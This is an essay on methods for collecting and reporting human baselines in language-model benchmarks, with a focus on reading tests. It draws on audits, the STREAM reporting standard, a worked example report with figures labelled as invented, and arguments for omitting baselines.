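Most benchmark papers have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 conference papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Their data list 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without. (The total exceeds 445, presumably because a few papers have more than one entry.) Only 16% of the papers used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results, so many of the human baselines probably lack a margin of error.

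Papers that report a human score often don't explain how the researchers obtained it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 papers on visual question answering, in which people or machines answer questions about an image. Of the 49 papers that had a human baseline, 28 did not say how many people took part, and only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that the baselines may still have been collected carefully, since the audit shows only that the documentation is missing.

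That audit concerns images, so the shares may differ for reading tests, but time and the order of presentation matter for texts too. Kang and colleagues tested 100 people online on 960 image questions. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second. On OneStopQA, people who saw the question before the paragraph scored about 6 points higher than those who saw it afterwards. Screen resolution hardly matters for a text that people can read comfortably.

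### Choosing the people

Researchers should first decide which people the score should describe. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults, which suits claims about people in general. A test built on medical case reports should also be given to doctors, and a school exam should be given to pupils of the right age. If a paper doesn't state the population, "human performance" could refer to any of these groups.

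In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues recommend reporting the number of participants, how they were hired, their hourly pay, and their nationality, languages and areas of expertise. Languages matter especially on a reading test, because a low score may only mean that participants were reading in their second language.

Nobody who wrote the questions or set the gold answers should take part in the human baseline, because they know what kind of answer scores well. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems build other AI agents, had two people other than its authors attempt each task. Two people are enough to show that a task is feasible, but too few for a reliable average.

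### Giving people and machines the same test

People and machines should get the same questions, text, answer options and scoring rule. The number of options alone can change the result substantially. Kang and colleagues tested people on questions cut down to two answer options, and when they restored the original options, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

If people can't answer the whole test, researchers can score the machine on the part that people did answer. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand sound, had 24 people work on a random sample of 640 of its roughly 6,000 questions. It then calculated the models' scores on the same 640 questions and averaged them in the same way.

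Borrowing a human score from an earlier study is riskier. *CogArena* (2026) took most of its baselines from published psychology experiments and warns that a difference between people and machines could come from its own versions of the tasks. In one task, its pictures are probably easier to recognise than the original photographs, so the borrowed score makes the machines look too good. The same would happen if someone simplified the passages of a reading test and kept the old human baseline.

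Time is an exception, because a limit that is generous for a machine can be far too short for a person. It is better to give people enough time and report how long they took.

Researchers also need to report whether participants could use a search engine or AI. Participants in AppSci-Bench could use an AI coding assistant, so their scores measure how well people do with AI help. If workers on a reading test pasted the passage into a chatbot, the human baseline would measure the chatbot's performance instead of their own.

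### Instructions, attention checks and individual answers

A pilot with a few people who won't take part in the main test can reveal unclear instructions, like those that probably lowered human scores on the Quora questions in GLUE. Pilot readers should explain their answers so that researchers can tell whether they misread the passage or the task. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend asking for explanations in the main test as well, partly because people pay more attention when they have to justify a choice. People should get some practice questions with the gold answers, and the machine should get the same examples.

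Attention checks, which typically tell the reader to pick a particular option such as the second, identify people who click through without reading. Checks should be easy enough for any attentive person to pass, since harder ones also remove weaker readers and raise the score. Kang and colleagues used eight checks and accepted up to two failures, and 84 of their 100 online participants passed all eight. Researchers should set the exclusion rule in advance and report the score with and without the people they exclude.

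Several people should answer each question. Researchers can then report both the average individual score and the score of the majority vote, so that the machine can be compared with a typical reader and with a group. Disagreement among careful readers also helps locate faulty questions. A separate group who haven't seen the gold answers should judge whether each question is valid.

Researchers should release each person's answers, with a code in place of the name. As Tedeschi and colleagues point out, others can then recalculate the human score with a new measure and compare the best and worst readers. *CogGym* (2026), a system for running the same experiments on people and models, stores both sets of answers under the same question labels, so they are easy to compare question by question.

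Releasing participants' answers gives away the gold answer when nearly everyone chose the same option, and a developer might train a model on it. For a secret test set, researchers can publish only whether each answer was right.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

AI companies often quote human scores in the reports they publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for such reports after consulting 23 experts. They wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but its items on human baselines apply to reading tests with little change:

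| Topic | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Margin of error, reason for the choice of statistics, differences from the machine's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time a typical question took |
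| No human baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the machine's score | Details supporting the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative |

The company's own report has to include all this information, even if the benchmark's original paper already does. A company that wrote only "human baseline: 89.8" next to its SuperGLUE score would not meet this requirement, because its readers could not tell who the human test-takers were.

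McCaslin and colleagues worried that a badly run human baseline would be too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. On a reading test, a baseline that is too low makes a model look like a better reader than it is.

The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly and still describe a poor test. Its baseline items also don't require individual answers. Existing reports fall short even on the basics. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the full standard and found noticeable differences.

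### A model report

Suppose researchers have written a test of 300 questions, each with four options and its own passage of about 150 words. A report on the human baseline could be as short as this (all the figures are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | US adults, fluent in English, with at least a high-school education |
| Participants | 60 people from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and education; no question writers |
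| Conditions | Passage always visible; no time limit (median 65 seconds per question); ten practice questions with gold answers; no search engine or AI |
| Pay | $15 an hour, plus 10 cents per correct answer |
| Exclusions | Four more people, who failed both attention checks; including them would lower the individual score to 83.8% |
| Answers | 25 per person and five per question, 1,500 in total |
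| Average individual score | 86.0% ± 3.5 points; individuals ranged from 56% to 100% |
| Majority vote | 92.0% ± 3.1 points; ties count as wrong |
| Invalid questions | 12 of 300 (4%), according to at least two of three separate judges |
| Scores on the 288 valid questions | 87.6% for individuals, 93.8% for the vote |
| Machine | 91.0%, with the same passages, instructions and practice questions |
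| Data | Every answer, with codes for people and questions |

The margin on the individual score has two parts, one from the choice of people and one from the choice of questions. In this example, people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives ±2.5 points for 60 people. The share of correct answers per question has a standard deviation of 22 points, which gives another ±2.5 for 300 questions. Combined, they give √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about ±3.5. This is slightly too wide, because both parts include the chance variation in single answers. The margin on the vote covers only the choice of questions.

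The machine scored 5 points higher than the average participant. If we consider only these particular questions, the uncertainty in that lead comes from the choice of participants and is ±2.5 points. The machine scored about the same as the participants' vote. If each of the 12 invalid questions has two defensible answers, a perfect reader would be expected to match the answer key on 6 of them, as well as on all 288 valid questions. That puts the ceiling at 294 out of 300, or 98%, so the machine could still gain about 7 points by reading better.

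*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* suggests also reporting the share of people the machine outperforms. Here the researchers would compare the machine with each person on that person's 25 questions. They might find that it beat 37 of the 60 people, tied with 8 and lost to 15. These counts would describe its standing among readers better than a single average.

Collecting these answers would cost about $600 before the panel's fees, because 60 people would each work for about half an hour.

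### The case for leaving the baseline out

One objection is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Makers of psychological and educational tests choose and check the questions using a particular human population, and a score may not mean the same thing outside that population.

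Their main requirement is measurement invariance, which means that among test-takers with the same underlying ability, the distribution of scores must not depend on group. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the ability, y is its level and g is the group.

Suppose people get 90% of questions about motives and 70% of questions about dates right, while a machine gets 70% of the motive questions and 90% of the date questions right. On a test with equal numbers of both, people and the machine each score 80%. If four-fifths of the questions are about motives, people score 86% and the machine 74%. Changing the mix of questions widens the human–machine gap from zero to 12 points, with no change in how well either reads.

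Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, give a more practical argument. They deliberately report no human pass rate for MBABench-2.0, their benchmark of 101 tasks in which an AI agent builds a financial spreadsheet. The rate would depend on how experienced the people are, how long they have and whether a colleague reviews their work first. There is no standard choice for any of these, so baselines could differ greatly. The researchers add that having several qualified people do each task would be expensive, and that professional standards depend on what the work requires, not on how often people meet them.

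*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against focusing on AI that outperforms people while working alone.

### How strong are these objections?

Sühr and colleagues mainly oppose treating test scores as evidence of human traits such as intelligence or personality. They accept that comparing people and language models on human tests can be valuable. The model report above states only that a machine answered more of 300 questions correctly than 60 people did on average, which is true whatever the test measures. Their objection applies much more strongly to the claim that the machine reads better than people.

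Existing results suggest that measurement invariance often fails on reading tests. If it held, questions that are hard for people should also be hard for machines, but the link is weak. A proper check would estimate each question's difficulty separately for people and for models, which requires individual answers from both and a defined population of models. Sühr and colleagues consider defining that population an open problem, since thousands of published models derive from a few originals.

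They also discuss the defence that a benchmark's ranking of models often stays the same when researchers rebuild the test. They accept this for models that learned from the same data, but people and machines learn in very different ways, so a gap between them on one test may not appear on another. Miller and colleagues' results support this, since XLNet matched people on SQuAD but not on Amazon reviews. This is a good reason not to generalise from one gap, but researchers discovered it by measuring human baselines on both kinds of text.

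Machine scores also depend on the test setting, which weakens the argument about canonical settings. Poeltl and colleagues ran models in up to four software environments, such as a chat website or an Excel add-in, and reported the results for each. The same model's pass rate could change drastically between environments. Researchers can likewise publish two or three human baselines under stated conditions, as Kang and colleagues did with four, or agree on one standard condition. For image questions, Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first and setting no time limit, and the same rule would work for most short reading tests.

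Cost is the better reason to omit a baseline. The hardest MBABench-2.0 task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. Paying five people $100 an hour would cost $16,500 for that task alone. Cost rarely justifies omitting a baseline for a test on short passages, but it might for a test on whole novels.

### What to report instead

Without a human baseline, researchers should at least show that each question is answerable. On a reading test, they can mark the sentences that support the gold answer and ask someone who hasn't seen that answer to work from the full text. For MBABench-2.0, finance experts wrote a complete solution to every task, which proves that correct results are possible. The solutions are weaker evidence about the benchmark's many rules for layout and clarity, because the researchers showed that a solution could satisfy each rule, sometimes after changes, but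 not that one spreadsheet could satisfy them all. Showing that a task can be done also doesn't show how many people would succeed.

Difficulty labels are a little more informative. MBABench-2.0 rated each task by the expertise it demands, and AI agents did worse on tasks with higher ratings, so the labels seem to reflect real differences in difficulty. But labels can still misrepresent what people find difficult. In RACE, the high-school questions looked harder than the middle-school ones, but faulty questions explained nearly all of the difference. It would be safer to test a sample of questions at each level on readers, or at least to ask people to rate a task after attempting it, as AppSci-Bench did.

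An estimate of how long a task would take a person shows how large the task is. A 95,000-word novel takes about six and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute, which explains why nobody tested hundreds of people on it. But a long text can have easy questions, so time is a poor measure of difficulty. Estimates also need checking against the times of a few people who actually do the task.

Some developers compare a new model only with stronger ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept this for models that are not among the most advanced, but warn that the standard of comparison rises with every release and can hide how capable the models have become. As an alternative, they suggest asking a panel of experts in advance what score would be significant. For a reading test, a panel of teachers could decide what score a competent 15-year-old should reach, though this would set a standard rather than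 measure what pupils can do.

McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline to be that collecting one is infeasible or that the result would be uninformative. A baseline is uninformative when the questions are trivially easy for people, or when weaker models have already scored far above human experts. On an easy reading test, checking a few careful readers is enough to establish that people get nearly everything right, and a larger study would add little.
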